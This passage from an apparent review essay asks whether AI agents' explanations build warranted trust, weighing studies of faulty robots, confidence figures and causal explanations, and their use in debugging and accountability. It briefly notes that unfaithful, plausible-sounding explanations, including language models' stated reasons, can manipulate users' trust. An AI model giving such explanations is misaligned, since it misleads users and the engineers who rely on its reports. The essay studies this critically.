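When researchers write that explanations build appropriate trust, they seem to have an argument like this in mind:

1. The explanation is faithful, so it reports what actually produced the decision.
2. The listener understands it.
3. What the listener understands reveals how competent the agent is, or when it is likely to fail.
4. The listener adjusts their trust and reliance to match.

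If all four premises hold, people who receive explanations will trust the agent for good reason. A different kind of evidence counts against each premise.

Agents that reason from explicit rules do best on the first premise, provided that they report the rules they used. Post-hoc accounts of neural networks and the stated reasons of language models do worse, as the previous section described. We cannot expect listeners to notice the difference. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites Lakkaraju and Bastani's finding that plausible but incorrect reasons can manipulate people's trust. An unfaithful explanation can therefore produce the trust ratings a designer hoped for.

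Many studies test the second premise by asking people whether they understand, which is not good enough. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, people who heard only a confidence figure rated their understanding of the faulty robot's decision-making at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 3.66 for people who heard no explanation. Yet "I am 78% confident" does not explain how the robot makes decisions, and these people had no way to find out that the camera was broken. Wang and colleagues call this concerning and acknowledge that they did not test what people knew. Prediction tests are a better measure, and they showed that Edmonds and colleagues' symbolic display and the StarCraft agent's causal explanations both improved understanding.

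Designers most easily overlook the third premise, because an explanation can be faithful and clear without revealing anything about the agent's competence. The block robot gives the same answer whether or not its camera is right. The explanation with two sensors was truthful, but people who received it completed no more missions than people who received no explanation.

An explanation has to help people tell when to trust a model, which it can do without making the model more accurate. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that answers yes-or-no questions and is right only half the time, which seems useless until an explanation reveals that it is more reliable for some cases than for others. To use invented figures, suppose it is right 90% of the time for one half of the cases and 10% for the other. Someone who knows which half a case belongs to can follow the model in the first half and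 choose the opposite answer in the second, and will be right 90% of the time.

Whether an explanation reveals competence also depends on what the listener knows. Somebody who knows about cups will see that the robot's rule about red cups is bad, but somebody who knows nothing about the task may be impressed just because the robot has a reason.

Even when the first three premises hold, people may not adjust. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their own ability relied too little on an AI's advice. People who are sure they know better have no reason to consider even an excellent explanation. *Assistant or Actor?* cites evidence that people form expectations of an AI system early and revise them only cautiously, so a good first impression could last after the system's performance gets worse. However, Wang and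 colleagues' participants did adjust their decisions, even though their trust ratings no longer differed between the faulty robot and the reliable one.

People can also trust an agent for good reason without any explanation. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish trust based on an agent's reasoning from trust based on its behaviour, such as a long record of success. The confidence figure is an intermediate case, because it improved people's decisions without describing any reasoning. It could help because it was lower when the sensors disagreed, whereas a constant 78% would have been useless. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* suggests testing whether estimates based on an agent's measured performance would lead to better-calibrated trust than the agent's self-reported confidence.

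An ordinary user who only needs to know whether to accept a result might find a well-tested reliability figure more useful than a proof tree. The proof tree becomes more valuable when the user can check the facts at its leaves, or when the agent faces a situation its past record does not cover.

### Debugging and accountability

A defender of explanations can reply that they have purposes besides building trust. Someone repairing an agent needs to know what went wrong, and someone assigning responsibility needs to know why the agent acted. An explanation can help both of them without making them trust the agent more.

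People made similar decisions whether the faulty robot gave a confidence figure or a report from three sensors, with no significant difference on any measure. But as Wang and colleagues point out, only the sensor report could help somebody find the fault. An engineer with a list of confidence figures would know only that something was wrong, but would know where to look if the robot repeatedly reported that its camera found no gunmen and its microphone picked up unfriendly voices.

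For debugging, a fall in trust may even be a sign that an explanation worked. If the full explanations of Winikoff's drone made people doubt it because it named the wrong task, they did what someone debugging the drone would want, but a study that scored explanations by trust ratings would give them lower scores.

There is less evidence on accountability. Winikoff cites an experiment on autonomous vehicles by Omeiza and colleagues, in which contrastive explanations did not significantly improve people's understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations. But people who received them were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

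This reply justifies building explanations, but it does not support the claim that they produce warranted trust. It also depends more on the first premise. A user given an unfaithful explanation may still make good decisions if the agent is reliable, but an engineer given the same explanation will repair the wrong part, and an investigator may blame the wrong person.
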